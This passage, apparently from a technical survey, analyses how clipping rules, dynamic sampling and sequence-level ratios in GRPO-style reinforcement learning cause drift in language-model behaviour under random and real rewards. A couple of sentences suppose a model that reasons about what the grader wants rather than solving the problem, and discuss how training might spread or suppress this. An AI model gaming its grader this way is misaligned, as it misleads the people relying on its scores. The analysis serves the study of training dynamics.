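| Both at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
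| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once while its average accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if it still tried a wider range of approaches. The 5-point gain is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs per setting. The gain was largest on AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%, or by three to four of the 30 problems. On MATH-500, pass@32 fell slightly, and the standard deviation between runs was 11.3 points, so at least one run probably went badly.

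In a sweep over 15 pairs of clipping limits, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, settings with higher entropy had higher pass@32, but mean@32 had no clear relation to entropy. When the lower limit was 0.1, entropy exploded with all three of the upper limits tested (0.2, 0.25 and 0.3), but when it was 0.15, entropy did not explode with any of them. Park and colleagues suggest that training may have a stable and an unstable regime, with a boundary that depends on both limits.

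### Could one pair of limits cancel the drift?

Under random rewards, entropy falls when the upper clipping limit is 0.2 and rises when there is no upper limit, so some limit above 0.2 should hold entropy steady, at least for a while. The limit needed would probably change during training, because a limit's effect depends on how far each update moves the policy and on the policy's shape, which becomes more concentrated as training proceeds.

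One pair of limits also cannot suit every token. In the two-token example, limits of 0.2 and 0.28 balanced the upward and downward push on a token at 10% when its log-odds moved by 0.15. By the same calculation, a token at 1% would still get 1.3 times as much push down as up, while a token at 35% would get more than three times as much push up as down.

Some methods therefore vary the limits from token to token. *DCPO* (2025) loosens them for tokens with a probability below $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, the only ones that can reach the upper limit. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization instead limits the absolute change in a token's probability. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* writes this rule as ordinary clipping with $\varepsilon$ divided by the token's old probability, which lets rare and common tokens move by the same amount. The rule still discards gradients according to the sign of the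 advantage, and the equal limits do not make it neutral. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a token at 5% can rise past 15%, but it cannot fall by 10 points, so clipping can counteract its chance gains but never its chance losses. The resulting push still favours the common token, but it should act less often than under ratio clipping because such large moves are uncommon.

Even keeping entropy perfectly constant would not hold each behaviour at its starting frequency, because very different policies can have the same entropy. If a model solves a problem by three methods with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, its entropy over methods is 0.95. Probabilities of 50%, 39.5% and 10.5% give the same entropy. If training moved the model from the first set to the second, the second method's probability would nearly double and the third's would nearly halve, without any change in entropy.

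Averaging entropy over tokens hides even more. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token solution decides between two methods, and the probabilities of those methods go from 65/35 to 95/5. The entropy at that token falls by 0.45, but a rise of only 0.00045 at each of the other 999 tokens would leave the average unchanged. Slightly more varied wording could cause that rise. Shifts of this size are realistic, since switching on one clipping limit for a single update changed average entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0016 in Park and colleagues' matched test.

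*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* gives a reason to expect such a mismatch. In its runs, clipping at the lower limit often affected low-entropy tokens, mostly formatting and code, while clipping at the upper limit often affected high-entropy tokens, including those important for reasoning. Limits whose effects on entropy cancel overall could therefore still raise entropy in formatting tokens and reduce it in tokens where the model chooses how to reason.

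The same problem affects two methods that adjust the limits during training, neither of which controls how often any particular behaviour occurs. At each step, *BAPO* (2025) raises both ends of the permitted range of ratios until tokens with positive advantages supply a target share of the loss. This makes upper clipping rarer and lower clipping more common, which should both raise entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) varies the limits to raise entropy early in training and lower it later. It found that fixed rules can also steer entropy but may reduce performance, because they treat all tokens alike.

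### Capping the weight instead of discarding the gradient

CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling) removes the cause of the problem. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, introduced it after GRPO failed to produce long reasoning in early experiments. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model. Their ratios tended to rise sharply after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates. Clip-higher helped less in this setting, which used each batch of rollouts for 16 rounds of updates.

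CISPO limits the importance ratio but keeps every token's gradient. With the lower bound switched off, as in MiniMax's experiments, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\text{sg}\big(\min\{\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon\}\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})\right].$$

The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") marks the capped ratio as a constant in the gradient computation. The ratio therefore acts only as a weight on each token's gradient, and a token beyond the cap still contributes to the policy update, with weight $1+\varepsilon$.

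CISPO therefore meets the sign criterion, because the capped ratio $c(\rho)=\min\{\rho,1+\varepsilon\}$ is the same for positive and negative advantages. For a given text and given parameters $\theta$, the expected update under random rewards is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(\rho)\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\;\big|\;\text{text},\theta\big]=c(\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[A]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=0.$$

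As before, this holds only if training uses each rollout once and keeps each group in a single minibatch. A lower bound on the weight would not change the result, as long as it applied to both signs of the advantage.

*One Act, Many Masks* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, illustrates the difference between ordinary clipping and CISPO with two samples. They have advantages of +1 and −1 and the same ratio, which is above the upper limit. Under ordinary clipping, only the negative sample keeps its gradient. Under CISPO, both keep their gradients with the same weight, so the gradients cancel if the samples are of the same token in the same context.

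Nobody appears to have published a random-reward test of this prediction. MiniMax's test used real rewards. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on DAPO's problems, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. A direct test would be easy to set up, because *MiniMax-M1* gives a general form of the objective with an optional mask that restores PPO's rule for discarding gradients. Researchers could train on coin-flip rewards with the mask on and off, over many seeds, and count how often each behaviour occurs. The runs would differ only in whether the rule depends on the advantage's sign. A consistent shift that appeared only with the mask on would be strong evidence that sign-dependent clipping causes the drift. If both sets shifted equally, the cause would lie elsewhere, for instance in the optimiser or in second-order effects that a zero average gradient does not rule out.

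With real rewards, the cap can still affect how equally rewarded behaviours share probability. If a rare correct method rises from 10% to 20% within one sampling phase, the token that selects it has a ratio of 2, and a cap of 1.28 removes 36% of its weight. A common method that rises from 60% to 70% has a ratio of 1.17 and keeps its full weight. The cap thus slows the rarer method, though GRPO would have stopped its rewarded samples from raising its probability any further. *MiniMax-M1* notes that capping slightly biases the gradient.

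MiniMax still used CISPO for its later models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Some related methods make clipping depend on the sign of the advantage again. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that CISPO often oscillates when entropy is high, and adds a rule that discards a token's gradient if the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below the lower limit. This restores lower clipping without upper clipping. Entropy rose under that combination in Park and colleagues' random-reward runs.

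Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, which works on whole responses, depends on the sign in another way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as giving every rewarded response a weight of 1 and every penalised response a weight equal to its ratio, capped at 1. If a response has become less probable, with a ratio of 0.8, its weight is +1 when rewarded and −0.8 when penalised, so coin-flip rewards raise its probability on average. Above a ratio of 1, the two weights cancel. The rule therefore pushes in the same direction as lower clipping, but it starts to act as soon as a response loses any probability.

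### Soft clipping

Soft clipping replaces the abrupt limit with a gradual one. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (SAPO), multiply each token's gradient by

$$w(\rho)=\text{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2}(\rho-1)\right),$$

which equals 1 when the ratio is 1 and shrinks smoothly as the ratio moves away in either direction. The temperature $\tau$ sets how fast it shrinks. With one temperature for all tokens, the weight would depend only on the ratio, and random rewards would leave the expected update at zero. But Gao and colleagues use 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones. They argue that a negative update is riskier because lowering one token raises many others, most of them irrelevant.

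At a ratio of 1.25 the weights are 0.985 and 0.983, so the resulting average push is less than 0.2% as strong as under hard clipping. It raises a token's probability whether that probability has risen or fallen so far. Since the ratios of rare tokens tend to move furthest, SAPO should slightly favour rare tokens over common ones.

In tests with a model derived from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, training was most stable when the negative temperature was 1.05, less stable at the neutral setting, where the positive and negative temperatures were equal, and least stable when the negative temperature was 0.95.

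Larger temperatures make the bias worse. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) got its best results with temperatures of 10 and 12, while a temperature of 1 made training collapse. Under SAPO's formula, temperatures of 10 and 12 give weights of 0.28 and 0.18 at a ratio of 1.25, and a push about a tenth as strong as hard clipping's.

*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko, 2026) also uses separate temperatures in its main method. One of the alternatives they tried is based on the Gumbel distribution. It has no temperature and treats both signs identically, so it meets the sign criterion. They describe it as a strong baseline, which suggests that a sign-independent rule need not perform badly.

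## What does dynamic sampling change?

Dynamic sampling, another part of DAPO, removes silent groups before the update, whereas clipping determines which gradients count within it. A group is silent when all its rollouts earn the same reward, which makes every advantage zero.

The training program draws a batch of prompts, samples $G$ rollouts for each and scores them. It throws out every group in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong, and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this with more prompts until the buffer holds a full batch, and only then updates the model. In the main run of *DAPO*, a full batch was 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

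Without this filter, silent groups take up places in the batch but contribute nothing. If half the groups are silent, the average gradient is half as large and noisier relative to its size. In DAPO's runs, the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising, so the problem gets worse as the model improves. Adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any addition in the paper.

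### How often the filter keeps a prompt

Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. If the rollouts are independent, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The filter keeps the group in every other case, so

$$P(\text{kept})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate on the prompt | Chance of being kept, $G=8$ | Chance of being kept, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|
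| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 99.997% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded success rates in Big-Math. On average, 44% of groups would be silent at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. Under the formula, groups for these problems are silent at any size, although more attempts might produce a different result.

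If 44% of groups are silent, dynamic sampling has to draw about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. The ratio can be higher in practice. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which trained a model to solve mathematics problems with software tools, filtered out 60.7% of its groups, so it sampled about 2.5 for each one it kept. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch and leaves places empty if too few candidates pass.

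*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling hardly affects total training time, because the longest rollouts determine how long a step takes when all rollouts run in parallel, and because the model needs fewer steps. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reports that, for a 1.5B model trained on an arithmetic game, dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and accuracy was better without it. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. That explanation does not fit DAPO's procedure, which discards whole groups, so the cause of the poor result is unclear.

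Other methods try to avoid the waste. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's difficulty before sampling and keeps those with intermediate predicted success rates. *GDEPO* (2026) resamples a hard prompt until a correct answer appears or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Without that maximum, a prompt with a 1% success rate would need about seven groups of 16 on average.

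### Random rewards

The filter considers only how many rollouts in a group earned the reward. When coin flips set the rewards, that number is unrelated to the text, so the kept groups have the same mix of prompts and behaviours as the discarded ones. Relabelling the rollouts does not change the filter's decision either, so the earlier proof that each advantage averages zero also holds for kept groups:

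$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid \text{kept},\,o_1,\dots,o_G]=0.$$

Dynamic sampling therefore adds no directional drift of its own, and it doesn't remove the drift caused by clipping, because clipping acts on the kept groups as it did before.

Chen and colleagues define a random reward as a fair coin flip, which hardly tests the filter. At $G=16$, only one group in 32,768 has identical rewards, so a run with 64 prompts per step would discard a group about once in 512 steps. Wu and colleagues define the reward with an adjustable probability but also set it to one half. The filter discards many more groups when rewards are rare.

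Suppose the coin rewards one response in 1,000. At $G=16$, the filter keeps 1.6% of groups, so the program samples about 63 groups for each one it keeps. Nearly every kept group has one rewarded response with an advantage of 3.87 and 15 others with −0.26 each. The batch is full of groups that each push the model towards one arbitrary response.

Shao and colleagues used this coin-flip reward without a filter in their 0.1% run, where about one of the 64 groups in each step contributed a gradient. With dynamic sampling, all 64 would have contributed, but each step would have required sampling about 4,000 groups. The noise in the average gradient would have been about eight times as large ($\sqrt{63}$), though AdamW's rescaling would undo part of the increase.

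If tokens crossed the clipping limits equally often, the filter would also strengthen clipping's push relative to that noise, from about a sixteenth of its strength under fair-coin rewards to about half. Dynamic sampling could therefore restore much of the drift lost when rewards are sparse.

### True rewards

With a real answer checker, the kept groups are no longer a random selection. Suppose the model solves half of the training prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. At $G=16$, the hard prompts supply only 13% of the kept groups. If the right behaviour on those prompts is rare, it gets little reinforcement. Even a kept group may contain no example of a rare correct method.

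The filter does not create this imbalance. A silent group contributes nothing whether or not the program discards it, so the hard prompts would supply 13% of the useful groups in plain GRPO too. More generally, let $\bar g(x)$ be the average update from prompt $x$, counting silent groups as zero, and let $Z$ be the share of all groups that the filter keeps. For on-policy updates with right-or-wrong rewards and no other terms in the objective, the average update with the filter is

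$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\bar g(x)].$$

This is the average update of plain GRPO multiplied by $1/Z$. Dynamic sampling therefore works like a larger batch and a higher learning rate, but doesn't rebalance the prompts. DAPO's gain from 42% to 50% doesn't show that filtering is better than sampling more, because the filtered run also generated more rollouts per step. The same caution applies to Bay and Yearick's simulation, in which dynamic sampling improved the hardest prompts fastest per step but sampled 3.5 times as many groups.

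The factor $1/Z$ grows as the model improves, from 1.8 when 44% of groups are silent to 10 when 90% are. In plain GRPO, the gradient shrinks as the model masters its training prompts, which can also slow any drift from clipping, although AdamW counteracts some of the shrinkage. Dynamic sampling keeps the batch full, but with groups from fewer and fewer prompts.

Late in training, more of those groups may be kept only because of checker errors. Suppose the model always solves 95% of the prompts and solves the other 5% about half the time, and the checker wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000. At $G=16$, about 23% of the kept groups would then come from checker errors. These groups add noise if the errors are random, but if the checker tends to reject a particular style of answer, they train the model to avoid that style.

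While the checker is accurate, every rollout on a prompt that the model always solves earns 1, so training on that prompt favours no behaviour over another. Suppose the model solves one such prompt by working on the problem in 80% of rollouts and by reasoning about what the grader wants in the other 20%. This split can still change, because all prompts share the model's parameters. If reasoning about the grader becomes more common on prompts that remain in the batch, whether through reward or through clipping, the change may carry over to the solved prompt.

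That would also be true in plain GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards alone. But when the objective has other terms, the filter can discard gradients that would have changed the model. A Kullback–Leibler penalty, for example, still acts on a group whose answers all receive the same reward. DAPO omits this penalty but penalizes very long answers. Its filter checks only correctness, so it discards a group of all-correct answers even when some are long enough to incur the length penalty.

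DAPO applies its filter each time it samples a prompt, so a solved prompt can return to the batch if the model starts to fail on it. The stricter filter in *ReNCE* (2026) keeps a group only if at least half the rollouts are wrong, and it permanently removes prompts with a success rate above 80%. If later training damages the model's behaviour on a removed prompt, training on that prompt can no longer correct it.

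### Giving hard prompts more weight

Two papers from 2026 argue that discarding silent groups distorts learning on hard prompts. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that an answer's average advantage is larger in the kept groups than in all groups, by a factor of $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ for correct answers and $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$ for wrong ones, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. For a 10% success rate and groups of eight, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92. The factor is larger for wrong answers because many of them were in all-wrong groups, where their advantage was zero. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled instead of making use of the rare correct ones.

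The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because filtering also makes correct answers more common. In this example, they are 10% of all rollouts but 17.6% of those kept. With frequency included, the total weights on correct and wrong answers each grow by a factor of 1.76. They must grow equally because the advantages in every group sum to zero.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) proves a related result for advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, a kept group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its average reward is at least 0.125. A correct answer then gets an advantage of at most 0.875, whereas the true success rate would give it 0.99. Yang and colleagues note that the group average is unbiased if silent groups are also counted. Since the filter only rescales the average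 update, giving hard prompts extra weight is better seen as a deliberate change of emphasis than as correcting a bias.

Such a change may still be useful. Gan and colleagues double the advantages of correct answers whenever fewer than half of a group's answers are correct. Yang and colleagues compare each group's success rate with a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. They enlarge positive advantages and shrink negative ones on prompts that are harder than usual, and do the reverse on easier prompts. Both teams added their methods to DAPO and reported average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, but they used different sets of benchmarks, so the accuracies are not comparable between papers.

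| Method | Model | DAPO | DAPO with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.55% | 39.63% |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 41.49% | 46.89% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.5% | 28.1% |

When Yang and colleagues added their method to plain GRPO, the gain on MATH-500 came mainly from the hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which fits the intended effect. Gan and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run and used AIME 2024, one of their seven benchmarks, for validation, so their figures may be somewhat optimistic for all methods. On the 4B model, multiplying by 1.5 instead of 2 gave 38.97%, and multiplying by 2.5 gave 36.31%. These tests don't show whether correct answers need special treatment. Doubling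 the advantages of both correct and wrong answers on hard prompts would help test this.

Gan and colleagues also found that their method solved more problems at least once in 8 or 32 tries (62.06% against 55.90% on the 4B model). They take this as evidence that the model does not collapse onto a single approach. But the measure only counts solved problems, so a model that used one approach could also score higher if that approach worked on more problems.

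The methods behave differently under random rewards. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies every advantage in a group by the same weight, $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, where $k$ is the number of correct answers and $\gamma$ sets the strength. In its DAPO runs, which did not use dynamic sampling, this raised average pass@256 from 69.3% to 72.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The advantages in each group still sum to zero, so the weight adds no direction under random rewards. Yang and colleagues' weights depend on the sign of the advantage, but when a fair coin sets the rewards and the running estimate is one half, the effects on groups with few rewards cancel those on groups with many, on average.

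Doubling only the positive advantages has no such counterpart. With a fair coin and groups of 16, the doubling makes the average positive contribution about 1.4 times as large as the negative one. Without clipping, the surplus would still average to zero over all possible responses, because each would be reinforced in proportion to its probability. With clipping, the doubling makes the downward push on tokens above the upper limit about 1.4 times as strong and leaves the upward push from the lower limit unchanged. In the earlier example of a token at 10%, limits of 0.2 and 0.28 balanced the two pushes when log-odds moved by 0.15. Doubling the positive advantages would make the downward push about 1.4 times the upward one, so the drift would again favour the common token.

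## Does clipping whole responses instead of tokens remove the drift?

GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO clip each token separately, while Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba introduced GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) to stop the training of large models from collapsing. They were not concerned with drift, but their change affects which gradients clipping discards.

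### From token ratios to a response ratio

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample with the ratio of its probabilities under the two. This correction works only when averaged over many samples. Zheng and colleagues object that GRPO draws just one token from each next-token distribution, so a token's ratio adds noise instead of correcting the mismatch, and the noise accumulates over a long response. They argue that the ratio should cover the whole response, since that is what the checker rewards.

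The objection has some merit, because a group contains $G$ samples from the distribution over responses but usually only one from each next-token distribution. However, averaging over a large batch also reduces the noise in single-token ratios, so the problem is a matter of degree.

The probability ratio of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which can become huge or tiny over hundreds of tokens. GSPO therefore takes a root that depends on the response's length:

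$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}=\exp\left(\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and nothing else changes, $s_i$ is 1.0007. The objective then clips $s_i$ once per response:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big\{s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big\}\right].$$

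The advantage $A_i$ is the same as in GRPO. Leaving clipping aside, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}s_iA_i\,\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})\right].$$

GRPO's gradient has each token's own ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ inside the inner sum, whereas GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same weight.

Taking the root also means that $s_i$ is no longer a true importance weight. In the example above, the response has become twice as probable, but GSPO gives it a weight of 1.0007. The ratio therefore corrects for very little and mainly determines which responses clipping discards.

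### Much tighter limits and much more clipping

Since $s_i$ stays so close to 1, the clipping limits have to be very tight. Zheng and colleagues set them 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above 1, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their GRPO comparison runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in this kind of training, warns that a limit of 0.2 copied into GSPO would clip almost nothing.

GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO when each uses its own clipping limits, and Zheng and colleagues found that adjusting the limits did not change this order of magnitude. *ESPO* (2025) also found that sequence-level methods had the highest clipping rates, because a single ratio can discard every token in a response.

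*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough estimate of how often GSPO clips responses. Across 217,454 responses, the logarithm of a response's full probability ratio had a standard deviation of about $0.0304\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the length in tokens. GSPO's limits on that logarithm grow in proportion to $L$, faster than the standard deviation, so short responses cross them more often. If the logarithm averages zero and the rewards are fair coin flips, GSPO would clip about 36% of 1,000-token responses and 23% of 4,000-token ones. The standard deviation depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, so other runs could differ considerably. In a GSPO run with Qwen3-8B-Base, the observed clipping rate fell clearly with length.

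GSPO learned faster than GRPO in Zheng and colleagues' tests, even though it used fewer tokens. They trained a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks ("experts"). In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one update changed about 10% of the experts that the same rollout activated. This made token probabilities jump, and GRPO did not converge properly unless the team stored the old choice of experts and reused it when computing the ratios. GSPO trained stably without this workaround.

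Later results on stability are mixed. *ARLArena* (2026) found that sequence-level clipping was a key factor in stable training of agents that act over many turns. But GSPO collapsed early in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, who are largely the same team that developed it. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), GSPO slightly outperformed GRPO when trained on outdated rollouts, but both eventually collapsed with the longer of two delays.

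### The sign criterion

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) write out GSPO's gradient case by case in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. As in GRPO, the rule for discarding gradients depends on the advantage's sign, so GSPO fails the sign criterion.

If chance has raised a response's ratio to 1.0005, for example, coin-flip rewards push it back down on average, as they do for a single token in GRPO. GSPO also clips far more often than GRPO.

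Clipping whole responses changes which tokens lose their gradients. In GRPO, a rare token easily crosses its own upper limit, while a very common token cannot reach it. GSPO keeps or discards the gradients of all tokens in a response together. A rare token can still matter because, as Li and colleagues show, a large change in a few tokens can push the whole response across a limit. In a 1,000-token response, one token whose probability rises from 10% to 15% is enough if the others stay the same.

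In the earlier example with two options at 90% and 10%, clipping under GRPO pushed the rarer option down after a chance rise about 1.7 times as hard as it pushed it up after a chance fall. If the same choice occurs once in a 1,000-token response, and the probabilities of the other tokens vary as much as Mao, Xiao and colleagues measured, GSPO's limits reduce this ratio to between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the assumed average change in the other tokens.

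The balance is better for two reasons. First, GRPO multiplies a token's gradient by that token's own ratio, which strengthens the push on a token whose probability has risen. GSPO instead uses the response's ratio, which is almost exactly 1. Second, whether a response crosses a clipping limit depends mostly on the other 999 tokens, so clipping affects responses with the common option nearly as often as those with the rare one.

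This rough calculation assumes that the probabilities of the other tokens vary equally after either choice. If one way of reasoning leads to text whose probability fluctuates more, its responses will cross the limits more often, and some preference could return. But GSPO should remove most of the preference for common tokens that comes from clipping tokens one by one.

### Which responses can escape upper clipping?

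In GRPO with a clipping range of 0.2, a token with an old probability above 0.833 can never reach the upper limit. A similar threshold exists for responses in GSPO. Zheng and colleagues do not state it, but it follows from their definition of the ratio.

The perplexity of a response under the old policy is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{old}}(o_i)=\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid x)^{-1/|o_i|}.$$

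It is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and larger if the text was less predictable. Since no response can have a probability above 1,

$$s_i=\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)^{1/|o_i|}\;\text{PPL}_{\text{old}}(o_i)\;\le\;\text{PPL}_{\text{old}}(o_i).$$

A response therefore cannot exceed the upper limit if its perplexity is at most $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. For a one-token response, this threshold is the same as in GRPO.

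At GSPO's limit of 0.0004, a response is exempt only if its perplexity is at most 1.0004, which almost no response achieves. Even if every token had a probability of 99%, the perplexity would be 1.01. A 1,000-token response is exempt only if the old policy would write exactly that text at least 67% of the time. One token with a probability of 65% would disqualify it, even if the model were certain of the other 999.

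In GRPO, by contrast, most tokens are exempt because the model is nearly certain of them. GSPO removes almost all of this protection for common behaviour. The main exceptions would be very repetitive policies and solutions that the model recites from memory.

Looser limits exempt more responses. With an upper limit of 0.0025, which some GSPO runs use, a 1,000-token response is exempt if its probability under the old policy is at least 8%.

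### GSPO still favours short correct answers

GSPO still divides by the group's standard deviation and by response length, the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. Dividing by length again favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that clipping in GSPO upsets the balance between these two effects. The lower limit is usually closer to 1 than the upper limit, so clipping should discard more penalised responses than rewarded ones. Rewarded responses then dominate the update, and the model learns to write shorter answers. The paper gives no counts of clipped responses to confirm that more penalised ones are discarded. But in its experiments with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, under otherwise identical conditions, responses grew longer with GRPO and much shorter with GSPO.

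The paper's correction, LUSPO, multiplies each term in the objective by the response's length. This cancels the $1/|o_i|$ in the gradient, so token weights across the batch differ only by their response's advantage and ratio. The table compares the two methods after training.

| Model | Method | Average response length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
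| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Responses were 51% longer with LUSPO on the smaller model and 63% longer on the larger one. Mao, Xiao and colleagues also found that response length was difficult to increase with GSPO, especially on a 1.7B model. But adding harder mathematics problems to the vision-language model's training set made its responses grow even under GSPO, so the length bias does not always prevent growth.

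The same combination could cause drift under random rewards. Dividing by length would not favour short or long responses by itself, because rewards and penalties cancel. But if clipping discards more penalised responses than rewarded ones, some net reinforcement remains, and dividing by length gives each token of a short response more of it than each token of a long one.

Suppose again that an early token commits the model to either a 200-token or a 400-token method. With GSPO's limits and the spread that Mao, Xiao and colleagues measured, the net upward push on the token that selects the shorter method is about 1.4 times as strong as the push on the token that selects the longer one. GSPO could therefore drift toward the shorter method even if the longer one was more common at the start. If longer reasoning includes thinking about how the grader works, this drift would tend to reduce such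 thinking even when the reward does not discourage it.

LUSPO removes the division but leaves the unequal clipping, so some drift in length could remain, and its direction would depend on the clipping limits. FSPO, a method by Mao, Xiao and colleagues, addresses the clipping instead. It sets limits on the logarithm of the full ratio that grow with $\sqrt{L}$, so that short and long responses cross them about equally often. On their measure of how unevenly clipping affects different lengths, where zero means perfectly even, GSPO scored 0.264 and FSPO scored 0.037. FSPO still clips according to the advantage's sign.

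### Is it the ratio or the clipping that helps?

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GSPO needs its importance weights. The paper trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with two versions of GSPO, neither of which divided by the standard deviation. One version multiplied each response's gradient by $s_i$ and the other did not. Both used $s_i$ to decide which responses to clip, with limits of 0.0006 and 0.0008. The learning curves of the two versions mostly overlapped.

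This result is unsurprising given the size of the weights. A rewarded response that survives clipping has a weight of at most 1.0008, and a penalised one has a weight of at least 0.9994. Most weights probably differ from 1 by a fraction of a percent, so removing them should change little.

Yao and colleagues conclude that GSPO probably works because of its clipping, though they call the evidence preliminary. The direct test would be to run GSPO without clipping, and they report no such run. They did run the equivalent test on token-level methods with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training on outdated rollouts collapsed without clipping, but with clipping it performed almost identically with or without importance weights.

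If they are right, the same part of GSPO both stabilises training and fails the sign criterion. Dropping the importance weights would not reduce drift, because a weight that does not depend on the advantage's sign does not bias the average update under random rewards.

### Evidence from entropy

Nobody appears to have published a run of GSPO on random or spurious rewards, though the search for one was limited. The closest evidence is in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), which measured entropy while training Qwen3 models with real rewards. The tasks were competition mathematics and AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Training with GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy, while GSPO and DAPO preserved considerably more.

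They attribute this partly to the asymmetric limits and partly to GSPO's tight limit on changes to short responses. In a response of about 600 tokens, GSPO's upper limit allows the probability of the whole text to rise by about 27%, which is close to what DAPO allows for a single token. The limit loosens as responses get longer. If every other token stays the same, a token at 10% could rise to 74% in a 5,000-token response before clipping affects it. GSPO therefore does little to limit changes to a single decisive choice in a long chain of reasoning.

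The comparison does not isolate sequence-level clipping. Petrenko and colleagues' GSPO runs also set the upper clipping limit higher than the lower one and did not divide by the standard deviation, while their GRPO runs used equal limits and did divide by it. DAPO, which clips tokens with asymmetric limits, also preserved entropy, so the asymmetry may explain much of the difference.
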